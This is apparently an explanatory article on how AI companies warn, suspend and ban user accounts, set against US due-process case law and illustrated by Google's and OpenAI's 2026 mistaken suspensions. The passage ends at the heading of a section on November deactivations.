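# Recourse and due process when AI providers or agents cut off users' access

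## How AI services cut users off, and what due process means

Companies that run AI services enforce their rules mainly through the user's account. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, can warn an account holder, suspend the account (a block the provider may lift) or terminate it (a permanent closure). "Ban" covers either suspension or termination when a provider does not distinguish them. Due process is the legal term for the procedure an authority owes people when it takes something from them. Courts developed the idea for governments, and most of its legal force applies only to them, but people also use its terms when they argue about AI accounts.

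A freelance translator who pays for ChatGPT and uses it every working day might paste in a chapter of a thriller in which a character plans a bombing, and ask for more natural English. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts activity into categories such as "fraud" or "allowed", labels the text as planning for violence. Software may then act alone, or an employee may look first, because OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* policy, last updated in May 2026, allows staff to review flagged content but doesn't require it. The translator loses access and gets an email with a link to an internal appeal, which is a request that the provider review its own decision. She explains that the bomber is fictional, but her client's deadline passes before OpenAI decides whether to restore the account or keep it blocked. If OpenAI later closes the account, she loses it permanently. If the flag was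 wrong, she is a false positive, a legitimate user whom the system treated as an offender.

### Signals and sanctions

Besides classifiers, OpenAI lists blocklists, reports from other users, reasoning models (which work through a case step by step before reaching a verdict) and hash-matching. In hash-matching, software reduces an uploaded image to a short string, the hash, and compares it with the hashes of images already known to be illegal, typically child sexual abuse material. A match is strong evidence of what the file is, but it doesn't show how the file reached the account. Classifying text is harder because the same words can be a threat, a line of dialogue or a question from a security researcher.

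Other signals concern the user's identity, location and payments. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists account creation from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, alongside repeated violations of its usage policy and breaches of its terms of service. A customer whose employer routes traffic through an unsupported country can look like someone signing up from there. OpenAI names fraud as a reason for closing accounts, and asks people who appeal to list any charges they do not recognise, with the last four digits of the card. Online services in general also link accounts that share a device, card or network address, to stop banned people from registering again. This can also link family members who share a computer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on enforcement do not describe device matching, so outsiders cannot tell how much either company relies on it.

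The mildest sanction is a warning. OpenAI uses warnings to give users a chance to correct the problem, sometimes by a deadline, after which it may close the account. Anthropic warns customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use Claude, when violations across the whole API account reach certain thresholds. A developer can therefore presumably receive a warning for what its own customers type. Temporary suspension is more severe, followed by permanent closure, and OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and past violations when choosing between them. OpenAI can also impose narrower restrictions, such as preventing a user from sharing particular content. A service-level restriction is similarly limited, blocking one product while the rest of the account keeps working.

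Some users are blocked without being accused of breaking any rules. OpenAI may lock an account because someone else seems to have broken into it, or disable one until the user completes an identity or age check. Anthropic may put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which cuts off access to that workspace even for members whose accounts are in good standing. An appeal form designed for disputing rule violations does little for these users, who need to prove who they are or get a colleague's activity examined.

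### The parts of due process

According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process*, procedural due process is meant to protect people from mistaken or unjustified losses. It does not forbid the loss itself, so a government may stop paying a benefit, and by analogy a company may close an account, if it has taken adequate care to get the decision right.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) gives American law's fullest list of what that care involves. New York City was stopping welfare payments after a letter and a review on paper, with a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that recipients must have a hearing before their payments stop, with timely notice of the reasons, a chance to present their case in person and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who relies only on the evidence and the rules.

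Notice and reasons come first because the rest of due process depends on them. A useful statement of reasons gives the decision, the facts and rule behind it, and how to challenge it. In its help centre, OpenAI tells people with closed accounts that the notice contains the reason and the next steps, but its moderation policy promises only that the company "may notify you with details and reasons". The help centre also provides a route for people who lost access and never received an email, which suggests that some users don't get one.

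The next element of due process is the chance to answer. The Court in *Goldberg* thought writing was a poor substitute for speaking, partly because people who argue in writing cannot adapt their argument to the points the decision-maker cares about. AI companies take appeals through forms and emails, which can work well enough if the user knows the charge. The translator who learns only that she broke a policy on violence has to guess which of several hundred conversations to explain.

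Under *Goldberg*, an official with some earlier involvement in a case could still count as an impartial decision-maker, as long as that official had not taken part in the decision under review. Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems, enforces the usage policy, and considers appeals. A large team can assign enforcement and appeals to different people, but Anthropic's appeal instructions do not specify that a different person will review the decision.

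Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's appeal instructions set a deadline for a decision, and Anthropic's include a note that replies are slower than normal after a recent launch. OpenAI promises to reverse its action when an appeal succeeds. That restores the account but doesn't make up for a lost week of work, whereas New York repaid welfare recipients everything it had wrongly withheld.

### Why the Constitution stops short of private companies

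The U.S. Constitution imposes none of these duties on OpenAI or Anthropic, because its due process clauses restrain governments. Two cases about utilities show why this matters. In Memphis, Willie and Mary Craft bought a house with two sets of gas and electricity meters and began to receive two bills. The utility cut them off five times for non-payment, although Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices and ask for an explanation. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them put their case to an employee with the power to correct the bill. The court found that suing afterwards was not an adequate substitute, because losing power does immediate harm and the sums were too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

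The city owned the Crafts' utility, but Catherine Jackson of York, Pennsylvania, bought her electricity from a private company, Metropolitan Edison, which disconnected her in October 1971. She asked the U.S. Supreme Court for what the Crafts would later win: notice, a hearing and a chance to pay whatever she owed. She lost six to three. Time reported that the majority found no constitutional duty to hold a hearing, even though the company was a state-regulated monopoly providing an essential service. An AI company with several competitors surely has no such duty either, since even a private electricity monopoly had none.

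A private body can still take on constitutional duties when the government compels its action, becomes entwined in carrying it out, or delegates a public function to it. A company closing an account under its own terms would ordinarily meet none of these conditions, but a ban ordered by a government agency might. *Memphis Light* also depended on Tennessee law, which let utilities cut service only for good cause and so gave the Crafts an entitlement that the Constitution protected. A customer whose supplier may stop service at will has no such entitlement, even if the government owns the supplier.

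Companies have constitutional rights too. AEI's *Online platforms and the wall of separation between government and private action*, an opinion piece from an American think tank, argues that courts should make it very hard to treat a business as the government when the business's own expression is at stake. The argument fits a social network choosing which posts to carry, but much less a suspension for suspected card fraud, where the company is hardly expressing anything.

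Private users therefore depend on their contract with the provider, on statutes, or on the provider's own policies, which it can change. One such statute, the EU's Digital Services Act, requires some online services to give reasons for cutting a user off.

### Weighing a safeguard: *Mathews v. Eldridge*

How much procedure is enough? American courts answer with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In 1972 officials told a man named Eldridge that medical evidence no longer supported his disability benefits. They gave reasons and invited him to send more evidence, then stopped the payments. He wanted a *Goldberg* hearing before the cut-off. The Court weighed three factors:

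1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra procedure would demand.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the Court presumed that he had more other resources than a welfare recipient would. Most cases were decided on doctors' reports, which are better suited to review on paper than disputes about whether somebody is telling the truth. Extra hearings would also cost money that might otherwise reach deserving claimants. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the presumption about Eldridge's resources speculative and noted that he had lost his home and furniture and that the family was sleeping in one bed.

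The parties also disputed the error rate. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the appealed decisions, or 3.3% of all decisions. The Court treated such figures as relevant but far from decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove the first decision had been careless.

The test can be used to assess the translator's case, though it does not bind an AI company. Her interest is greater than that of someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes, but smaller than that of a family without food. Rival services reduce her loss, as other public assistance did in Eldridge's case. Access to stored work can reduce it too. Anthropic, for example, lets banned users log in and export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. The second factor favours her more strongly. Whether a bombing is fictional depends on context, which one sentence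 from the user may settle, and asking for that sentence is easy. The considerations against her are the cost of staff to read replies and the harm a real bomber could do while they read.

On those facts, a hearing before any block looks excessive. A short suspension looks proportionate if the company sends a notice identifying the conversation and a person promptly reads her answer. Terminating her account before anyone has read that answer looks disproportionate. Every factor favours the company more when a newly created account is caught sending phishing messages. In *Mathews*, the Court also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of officials whom Congress had put in charge of the programme. That reasoning does not carry over to either case, because nobody has given OpenAI a comparable mandate.

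### Automated decisions

The *Mathews* Court was thinking of officials who decide cases one at a time. Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software disrupts the Court's calculation. She studied American agencies whose computers cut off benefits, pursued parents for child support and barred people from flights. Programmers changed policies when translating them into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, had caseworkers record whether homeless applicants were "beggars", a question that no federal or state food-stamp policy called for. Many systems kept no audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so agencies could not explain their decisions. Citron also expected hearings to help less than they should, because even reviewers with no personal connection to a case can show automation bias, the tendency to presume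 that the computer is right.

Her point about cost is the most original part. On a common economic reading, *Mathews* favours a safeguard when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of a mistaken decision, L is the loss that a mistake causes and C is the cost of the safeguard. For a hearing this works, because each new case needs another hearing. Finding a fault in software is different: the expense comes once and every later case benefits. Suppose that an expert examination costs $60,000 and spares each person whom the system judges an average of $300 in avoided errors. A court looking at one claimant compares $60,000 with $300 and refuses. Over a thousand claimants the benefit is $300,000. The same holds for a classifier that misreads fiction, where the translator's successful appeal is worth most if somebody uses it to correct the classifier as well as her account.

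Citron doubted that agencies would make such corrections unprompted. Officials study the failure when a terrorist boards a plane, but probably not when the system flags a four-year-old. She was more hopeful about commercial systems, and thought a bank would discard fraud-detection software that kept making mistakes. That holds where mistakes cost the company money, but an AI provider loses very little by wrongly banning a user on a free plan, while missing a criminal can cause a scandal. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, later extended the argument to automated scoring of individuals, and asked for a meaningful chance to challenge a score that puts someone in the wrong category.

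People want more from a procedure than accuracy. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey authorities partly because they regard the procedures as proper, not only because the results suit them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on this work to argue that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get an intelligible explanation, a chance to speak and signs of neutrality and respect. Providers therefore have some reason to explain even correct bans. But a courteous procedure might also lead people to accept wrong decisions. Abiri also argues that good procedure can make a company's rule less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's having that power.

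### The case for speed and secrecy

Providers have serious reasons to act first and explain little. If a fraudster is using a chatbot to write phishing messages, a week's notice gives him another week to find victims. New York made a similar argument in *Goldberg*, that prompt cut-offs protected public money. It lost only because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited for a hearing. Few AI users are in that position, so the case for suspending them before a hearing is strong. The same argument does not justify terminating their accounts before a hearing, because a suspension stops the phishing just as well.

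Scale is another reason to hear users after a ban rather than before it. One operator with a script can register thousands of accounts, and individual hearings for all of them would waste reviewers' time. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, so reviewing only the appeals is a far smaller job than hearing every user beforehand. Scripts can also file appeals, and OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process may lead to sanctions.

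The argument for secrecy is that offenders learn from explanations. Someone who discovers which phrase or device exposed an account can change it and return, and an operator with a thousand accounts can compare notices to work out where the rule's boundary lies. Citron accepted that national security might outweigh advance notice for people on the No Fly list, but insisted on strict notice almost everywhere else. The conflict is mild in the translator's case, because OpenAI could give her the date of the conversation and the rule on violence, which would let her answer without revealing the classifier's threshold. It is much stronger when stating the suspicious fact also reveals the detection method. Telling a fraudster that his laptop matches a banned account teaches him to buy another one, but an innocent person who bought that laptop second-hand needs the same information to know what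 to explain.

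## Google's mistaken account suspension of November 2026 and the risk of one login for everything

Google uses one login for Gmail, Photos, Drive, YouTube, payments and its AI tools, and many other companies' websites let people sign in with it too. Losing a Google account therefore cuts off access to many services at once. On 28 November 2026, the programmer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot on X showing that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw it.

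Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google disabled Dunnagan's account that weekend while he was trying to complete an identity check. He had to pass the check to use the models in Antigravity, a Google coding tool in which AI agents write software. The account was secondary, and he still had his main one. Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing tool tldraw, replied that he was "actually terrified" of using his subscription to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, promised Ruiz that Google would fix the problem. Dunnagan had his account back within a day.

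### What caused the suspension

Dunnagan first blamed Antigravity, a natural guess given the timing. But Faisal's *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (2026) reports that Google gave a different reason in its notice. Google told him that somebody appeared to have created or used the account alongside many others to break its policies, and that a computer program might have created it. Google would consider deleting the account in late 2027 if he did not resolve the suspension. Dunnagan had created the account himself a few years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026).

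After getting the account back, Dunnagan offered a new explanation. He thought he had set off Google's fraud detection by activating a gift trial after leaving the account inactive for some time. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, confirming that the cause was "automated account security signals, not Antigravity usage". On 30 November Google publicly called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and described it as a false positive from systems that look for hijacked or abusive accounts, much as a bank looks for fraud.

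This is plausible, because a dormant account that suddenly activates a free trial looks like one that a thief has broken into, or one that a spammer registered years ago and kept in reserve. But Google's statement leaves unclear whether AI products played any part, and neither IANS nor Faisal reports what the trial was for. If it was for a paid Gemini plan, signing up for an AI product helped trigger the flag, even though nothing Dunnagan did with the product mattered. The role of the identity check is also unclear. Something may have gone wrong during the check, or the check and the suspension may have been separate reactions to the same suspicious signals.

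Google called such mistakes rare but gave no rate. Even if it wrongly disabled only one in 100,000 of a billion accounts, it would lock out 10,000 owners. Dunnagan's quick recovery is weak evidence of how those owners would fare, because he had a viral post and the attention of a Google DeepMind employee. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form. They may also struggle to fill it in. Google told Dunnagan what it suspected, which is more than some providers do, but it didn't tell him which accounts or actions had raised the suspicion, and he guessed wrong.

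### How a lockout spreads

Someone who loses a main account is in much more trouble than Dunnagan was. They immediately lose their email, including messages from clients and anything their bank sends there. They may later lose accounts at other companies that send password resets to that address. For example, their electricity supplier will still accept their password, but if they forget it, the reset link will go to a mailbox they cannot open.

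Her accounts on websites where she signs in with Google are more exposed. Such a site usually holds no password for her. It sends her to Google, which checks who she is and returns a token, a string of characters that the site accepts as proof of her identity. Google won't issue a token for a disabled account, so she loses access to the site unless it offers another way in, even though the company that runs it has no complaint against her. Any personal AI agent that works through her Google mailbox or calendar also stops working. She may not discover the full damage for weeks, because some sites will keep her logged in until a session expires.

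A payments problem can spread to other Google services even when the owner can still log in. On the weekend of Dunnagan's suspension, another developer, Ed Andersen, wrote that Google had frozen his entire Payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken at a FamilyMart convenience store with his Android phone. He said the freeze stopped his AdSense account, which Google uses to pay out advertising income, and that this got his YouTube channel suspended from the YouTube Partner Program, which lets channels earn money from their videos.

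A purchase in a shop could affect a YouTube channel because these services are linked. PPC Land explains that AdSense accumulates a channel's earnings and pays them out once they reach a minimum. A channel without a working AdSense account can't collect its advertising income. PPC Land also reports that YouTube froze the advertising income of a guitar channel, Burnt Guitar Academy, because an address-verification letter never arrived. In its *Verify your account* form, Google warns people whose details it could not confirm that they may be unable to buy things from Google or use some of its products until they send a government-issued ID and a document with their name and address.

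Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, and then Elon Musk spread Andersen's story, which Musk described as a random account suspension. But Andersen had not said that he lost his whole Google account, and that affects which remedy would have helped him. He wanted Google to block individual services instead of entire accounts. By his own account, however, Google had started by blocking one service, and the harm came because other services depended on it. He needed Google to hold his payouts while it investigated but leave his channel in the Partner Program, so that he kept earning. Kilpatrick said he had contacted Andersen directly, but the reason for the original freeze remains unknown.

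### A father's medical photos

In an older case, a lockout spread this far and Google refused to reverse it. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she identified only as Mark. In February 2021 his toddler had a painful genital infection, and a nurse asked for photos before a video consultation. Mark took them with his Android phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account over "harmful content".

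Google uses hash-matching to compare files with known illegal images, and a classifier to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Hash-matching could not have caught Mark's photos because he had just taken them. People review what the classifier flags, and a Google executive told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. They had also flagged an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought must show his wife and son.

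Mark lost his email, his contacts, and the photos and videos of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because he used Google Fi, Google's mobile service, and without the number he could not receive the security codes that other services texted to him. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. The San Francisco police obtained his data from Google with a warrant, and their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked, so Mark learned of the investigation by mail. He sent Google the police report and appealed again. Google still did not restore the account, and it told Hill that it stood by its decision.

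Google had strong reasons to act quickly on the first flag. Child abuse material does severe harm, American law requires providers to report it when they find it, and a reviewer looking at a photo of a child's genitals may have no way of knowing that a nurse requested it. Google's rules can also forbid more than criminal law does, so the police finding did not oblige it to restore everything. But its case for keeping Mark out became much weaker once he had supplied the medical explanation and the police report. Even if Google still objected to particular files, it could have returned his contacts and phone number. In the terms of *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Mark stood to lose a great deal, while reading a police report was a small burden on Google.

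The case also shows the risk of relying on human review alone. People reviewed Mark's photos without the context at first, and they rejected his appeals even after he provided it.

### The Antigravity bans

In its November 2026 statement, Google tried to reassure Gemini and Antigravity users that they would not lose their email for breaking an AI tool's rules. It said it usually warns the user and then disables only the service concerned, which "would not affect access to the rest of your Google account". Google's conduct earlier that year only partly fits this description.

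PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that around 12 to 14 February, Antigravity users began to find that Google had cut them off with no warning email, grace period or obvious way to appeal. Some were paying $250 a month for Google's AI Ultra plan. They had connected their Antigravity login to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and open files on a user's computer. The connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use an account at another service without the password. Google sells Antigravity by subscription but expects people who use other companies' tools to pay through its API instead. An agent that runs day and night can use far more of a subscription than a person typing requests.

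Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said that a surge in "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other users, and that Google had needed a quick way to cut off that usage. VentureBeat quotes him conceding that some of these users did not know they were breaking the terms, and promising them a way to regain access. A follow-up by PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in many cases more than 90% of an account's traffic came from outside the product. VentureBeat also reported that OpenClaw's creator had just joined OpenAI, so the ban hurt a tool that a rival was backing.

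An overloaded service is a good reason to limit heavy users immediately, but a weaker reason to suspend them without notice. Google could have slowed their connections and emailed them the rule, which would have protected other customers just as well. "Malicious" also seems the wrong word for paying customers who misunderstood which programs their subscription covered.

How much access these users lost is disputed. Google said it had cut off only Antigravity, but several people said they had lost access to their whole Google accounts. One posted an email in which Google told him it had disabled his account for a policy violation, without mentioning OpenClaw. Others lost Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for using Gemini. A user in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported losing both Antigravity and Gemini CLI while the ordinary Gemini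 web app kept working.

The November case suggests how both claims could be true. Some users had connected OpenClaw to their Gmail, and software that reads a mailbox at odd hours can look like a hijacker. Google's security systems might therefore have disabled a few accounts separately from the Antigravity team's bans. Nobody has published evidence that this happened. If it did, Mohan could have been right about his own team's action even though some OpenClaw users lost access to their entire Google accounts.

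On 27 February Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. It kept the rule against using such tools with an Antigravity login but made it clearer. Its FAQ listed OpenClaw, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code as forbidden and recommended using an API key instead. Google also promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future.

The bans continued. Around the end of March, Google announced a "system-wide automated unban" on its forum, and at least one user in the thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* celebrated getting back in. Google banned another user in the thread who had been running OpenClaw with Kimi, a Chinese model, after OpenClaw fell back to an Antigravity connection left over from an old test.

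Restoring everyone at once is quick and spares innocent users from having to prove anything, but it doesn't tell the others what to stop doing. One user, who wrote a forum post titled *Appeal*, blamed OpenClaw for his first suspension and got his access back in three days. Google then suspended him again. He came to believe that the real cause was an extension that automatically sent messages to make his usage quota reset early. The error message mentioned only a "violation of Terms of Service", and a more specific one might have prevented the second suspension.

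Individual appeals seem to have worked unevenly. A subscriber in another thread, also titled *Appeal*, had used Claude Code with Antigravity for about an hour. He submitted Google's form three times without a reply, and his wife lost her access too. Another user replied that he had been waiting for 20 days himself. In *Appeal Request*, a user two weeks into a suspension compared Google to a utility that shuts off the power without due cause, and another had sent Google France a formal legal notice demanding his access back. These complaints show that some paying customers waited weeks without learning whether anyone had read their explanation, but they can't show how often Google fails to answer, because people whose appeals succeed quickly have little reason to post on a forum.

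### What a narrower block fixes

A service-level restriction would protect the translator from the opening example if she used Gemini instead of ChatGPT. If her thriller were wrongly flagged, she would lose the AI tool but could still email her client to explain the delay. She would still need a working appeal to get the tool back.

It would not have helped Dunnagan, because Google's security systems act on the whole account. When Google suspects a hijacking, it has to lock everything until the owner proves who she is, because a thief who loses access only to Antigravity can still read the victim's email and reset her bank password.

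When Google suspects that a bot created an account, it already has a milder option than suspension. Google explains in *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* that it may ask for extra proof that an account belongs to a real person. Anyone who declines can keep using the account without the features that spammers are likely to abuse. If Google had treated Dunnagan this way, he might have lost the trial but kept his mailbox. This would be too lenient for an account already sending spam, but it is sensible for a dormant account that has only started a trial.

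A single service can also contain most of what a customer needs. In *WORD OF CAUTION*, a customer describes using the Gemini API through Google Cloud, which rents out computing and storage, to test OpenClaw. Within 12 hours, on 31 March, Google froze his entire cloud account, which held both a data system he was building for his employer's marketing department and its backups. He accepted that he had broken the terms, but objected that Google had frozen everything and was slow to deal with the problem. Google could have blocked the API and left his stored data readable.

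Google's other remedy was to expand SMS verification from 1 December, so that more people could lift a suspension themselves with a code sent to their phone. Pichai said this would let them resolve these problems "in seconds, without waiting on us". It suits cases like Dunnagan's, where Google is unsure who controls the account, but it would not have helped Mark, because Google did not doubt that the photos were his, and he had lost his phone number along with his account.

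Text messages have weaknesses too. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Google is (and isn’t) planning with SMS account verification* reported that Google was phasing out SMS codes for two-step sign-in, where a user enters a code as well as a password. Criminals can trick a phone company into moving a victim's number to their own SIM card. If a hijacker has done this, an SMS code could let him back into an account that Google locked on suspicion of hijacking. That risk may be acceptable for a dormant account with a suspicious trial, but Google would need stronger proof if it saw signs of a real break-in.

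Google said a temporary lock does not delete emails, photos or files, but TechSpot reported that users on X replied that theirs had vanished even after they regained access. Those claims are unconfirmed, but a copy stored with another company would protect users either way.

Many developers instead decided to keep Gemini away from their main accounts. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, complained that Google could ban him with "No warning. No due process." Others recommended creating a spare Google account just for trying new models. This limits the damage if Google bans the spare, but it may make a ban more likely because fraud systems look for people who run several accounts. Dunnagan's suspension also began with a little-used secondary account.

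## OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026 and what the contracts of AI services promise

In June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended a batch of accounts and then restored them together, apparently without making each owner win an appeal. That November, Google wrongly disabled Noah Dunnagan's account and restored it within a day, after millions of people had seen his post.

### The fault of 5 June

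The times below come from *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a record of OpenAI's updates kept by the outage tracker Pingoru. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Time (UTC) | OpenAI's update |
|---|---|
| 5 June, 13:26 | It is investigating problems with login and with Codex on the web, in the app, in the command line, in the VS Code editor and through the API |
| 14:20 | It has found a problem with account access and is working on a fix |
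| 15:19 | A fault has wrongly suspended some accounts; it is restoring them and dealing with the effects on subscriptions and credits |
| 16:09 | All services have recovered |
| 19:09 | Users have their access back, but work on subscriptions and credits continues |
| 20:53 | All affected users should have received an email |
| 21:19 | It is finding more affected users |
| 6 June, 06:16 | Wrongly suspended users have their access back and an email about their account |

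OpenAI admitted the mistake less than two hours after its first update but needed another 15 hours to finish the repairs. Letting people log in again was easier than restoring what they had paid for, because a suspension can also cancel a subscription or wipe out prepaid credits, and lifting it doesn't necessarily bring those back. When OpenAI announced at 16:09 that everything had recovered, its services were working again, but some customers' accounts were not yet fully restored.

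OpenAI has not published the cause of the incident or how many accounts it affected, on its status page or elsewhere. Pingoru lists the incident as "minor", but without that number nobody outside the company can judge whether the label is fair. Not everyone who failed to log in that day had lost an account, because a separate fault, reported in OpenAI's *Users unable to sign in using Microsoft personal accounts* (2026), kept some people out for just over an hour.

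### Users who stayed locked out

Some users wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that the repair had not restored their accounts. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917, a computer science student, gave the time of the ban as 17:53 UTC on 5 June. This was more than an hour and a half after OpenAI announced the recovery, so either the fault was still causing suspensions or this ban had another cause. OpenAI's support account moved the conversation to a private ticket, and the outcome is unknown.

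Another user, rvarella, received a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of the appeal (*Account Deactivated*). Support first suggested appealing again. When rvarella replied that the system would not allow it, support said that the relevant team had reviewed the account, the outcome stood, and it could give no further information. rvarella had asked how to "prove that I have not done something" that nobody would describe.

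These posts don't prove that OpenAI got either case wrong. It presumably bans some people correctly every day, and anyone it banned correctly on 5 June could claim to be among those suspended by mistake. But OpenAI had not told rvarella enough for a real defence, whether or not the ban was correct.

The most detailed complaint was *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, by Madbaron (2026), an American living in the Baltics. Madbaron woke before most Americans, found the account banned and appealed at once, and a reply soon confirmed the ban. According to the post, OpenAI later told everyone to wait while it fixed the problem, and people who had not appealed got their accounts back, but Madbaron did not. Support wrote that it could not "override or manually re-review" a final decision, and sympathised "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place".

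OpenAI's support account disputed part of this, saying that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. Madbaron's post gives some support to the earlier date, since it places the ban "probably on Thursday" and the mass suspension was on Friday 5 June. In an earlier reply, the support account had mistakenly dated the mass suspension to 5 July, although the exchange took place in mid-June.

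So Madbaron may not have been affected by the fault. But the rule that support described is still a problem. If a refusal stays final even after engineers discover that the evidence was wrong, a user who appeals quickly can end up worse off than one who does nothing.

### Why appeals fail together

An internal appeal works best when the reviewer can see something that wasn't considered in the first decision. The translator whose thriller looked like a bomb plot can point to the rest of the chapter. But a software fault may corrupt the record the reviewer reads.

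Suppose a fraud system wrongly marks 10,000 accounts as belonging to a banned spammer. If reviewers can check the evidence independently and catch four in five mistakes, 2,000 users remain banned after one appeal and 400 after a second. Now suppose that for 9,000 of the users, the reviewer sees only the false mark and cannot check it. Those users lose every appeal. Of the other 1,000, 40 are still banned after two appeals, which leaves 9,040 users locked out in total.

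Such errors are correlated, meaning that when the first decision is wrong, the second is likely to be wrong too. Replacing software with people doesn't help if the people read the same false entry. A sincere denial doesn't help either, because a real spammer would also write that the account was his own and that he had never shared it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what its reviewers looked at on 5 June, so it isn't clear how many refusals, if any, resulted from such errors.

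In a bulk correction, engineers find the faulty rule, list every account it changed, and reverse the change for all of them. Users don't have to prove anything, and even those who never appealed or noticed the error benefit. Danielle Citron had this kind of repair in mind when she argued that fixing software once helps everyone it is later used to judge.

It also depends on the audit trail that she found missing in government systems. If the provider did not log which rule caused each suspension, it can't tell users suspended by the fault from those it banned for other reasons. Its list of affected users may then miss some people, and OpenAI was still finding more at 21:19. The list may also include too many, since a faulty rule will catch some real fraudsters by accident. The provider can keep those users blocked where separate evidence supports it.

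The last step is to reopen every appeal that reviewers refused based on the faulty record. Judging by the email Madbaron quoted, support had no way to do this. A provider could also stop issuing final refusals when appeals surge, since a surge is one of the first signs that something has broken. This would add little risk, because the accounts would stay suspended in the meantime. Users would still need individual appeals to correct isolated mistakes like the translator's, because a search for a faulty rule would not find them.

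### The complaints of late June

Three weeks later OpenAI acknowledged two more faults. Its status notice of 25 June, *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), reported a billing problem that lasted about ten hours. Users who lose a subscription normally drop to the free plan, which is much milder than losing the account. Pulsetic's *Codex Usage Limits Depleting Faster Than Expected* (2026) describes the second fault, which lasted from 26 to 29 June. OpenAI traced some of the complaints to its abuse and fraud prevention systems, which had wrongly limited how much certain accounts could use Codex.

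During the same days, users reported that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts entirely. Many of them paid for Pro, a plan costing up to $200 a month. Several posters in the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* were security specialists who said OpenAI had approved them for its cybersecurity programme. One reported a refusal within ten minutes. The support account said a team was investigating the bans and promised to post the cause there when it knew more.

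At least one of these bans was a mistake. A user in the thread quoted an email in which OpenAI apologised and admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account. He had paid on 7 June and lost access on 25 June. When OpenAI restored his account, he found it on the free plan, although OpenAI had taken care of subscriptions after the 5 June fault. On a $200 plan, the 12 days left in his billing period were worth about $80.

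Users suspected that the bans and the acknowledged faults had the same cause, which is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. *Switching subscription plans can lead to account bans* (2026), a user thread, suggested instead that changing plans triggered the bans. Most of its posters had recently changed plans, but the thread's title would have attracted such people, and one poster had upgraded in May and renewed in June without changing plans.

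One user in the same thread had downgraded from Pro through Google Play, which sent him a routine cancellation receipt on 26 June. OpenAI's support then wrote that he might have filed a payment dispute and should withdraw it with his bank, after which he could log in and change his plan. He replied that he had filed no dispute and could not log in. OpenAI upheld the ban with a template reply. If his account is accurate, this is a good example of a correlated error, because the billing record wrongly showed a dispute and anyone who trusted the record would refuse the appeal.

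Another poster, in *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026), received two incompatible refusals. OpenAI first replied that it had reviewed his appeal and stood by the decision. Then on 30 June, four days after the ban, it rejected an appeal for arriving more than 180 days late. He also noted that Codex reads files in a user's workspace while it works, so a classifier might flag material that the agent opened but the user never typed. He asked OpenAI to say roughly what kind of violation it suspected, when it had happened and in which product, without revealing how it had detected it. OpenAI could have told him this at very little risk.

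OpenAI eventually closed the thread about subscription plans and asked users to stop opening public topics about individual bans. Its reason was fair, since people were posting user IDs and billing details. But users had also been comparing cases there, which is how outsiders notice that a fault may have hit many accounts. With private tickets, only OpenAI can see the pattern. OpenAI could have protected everyone's privacy and told the public more by posting a running count of suspensions and reversals on its status page.

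### The deactivations of November

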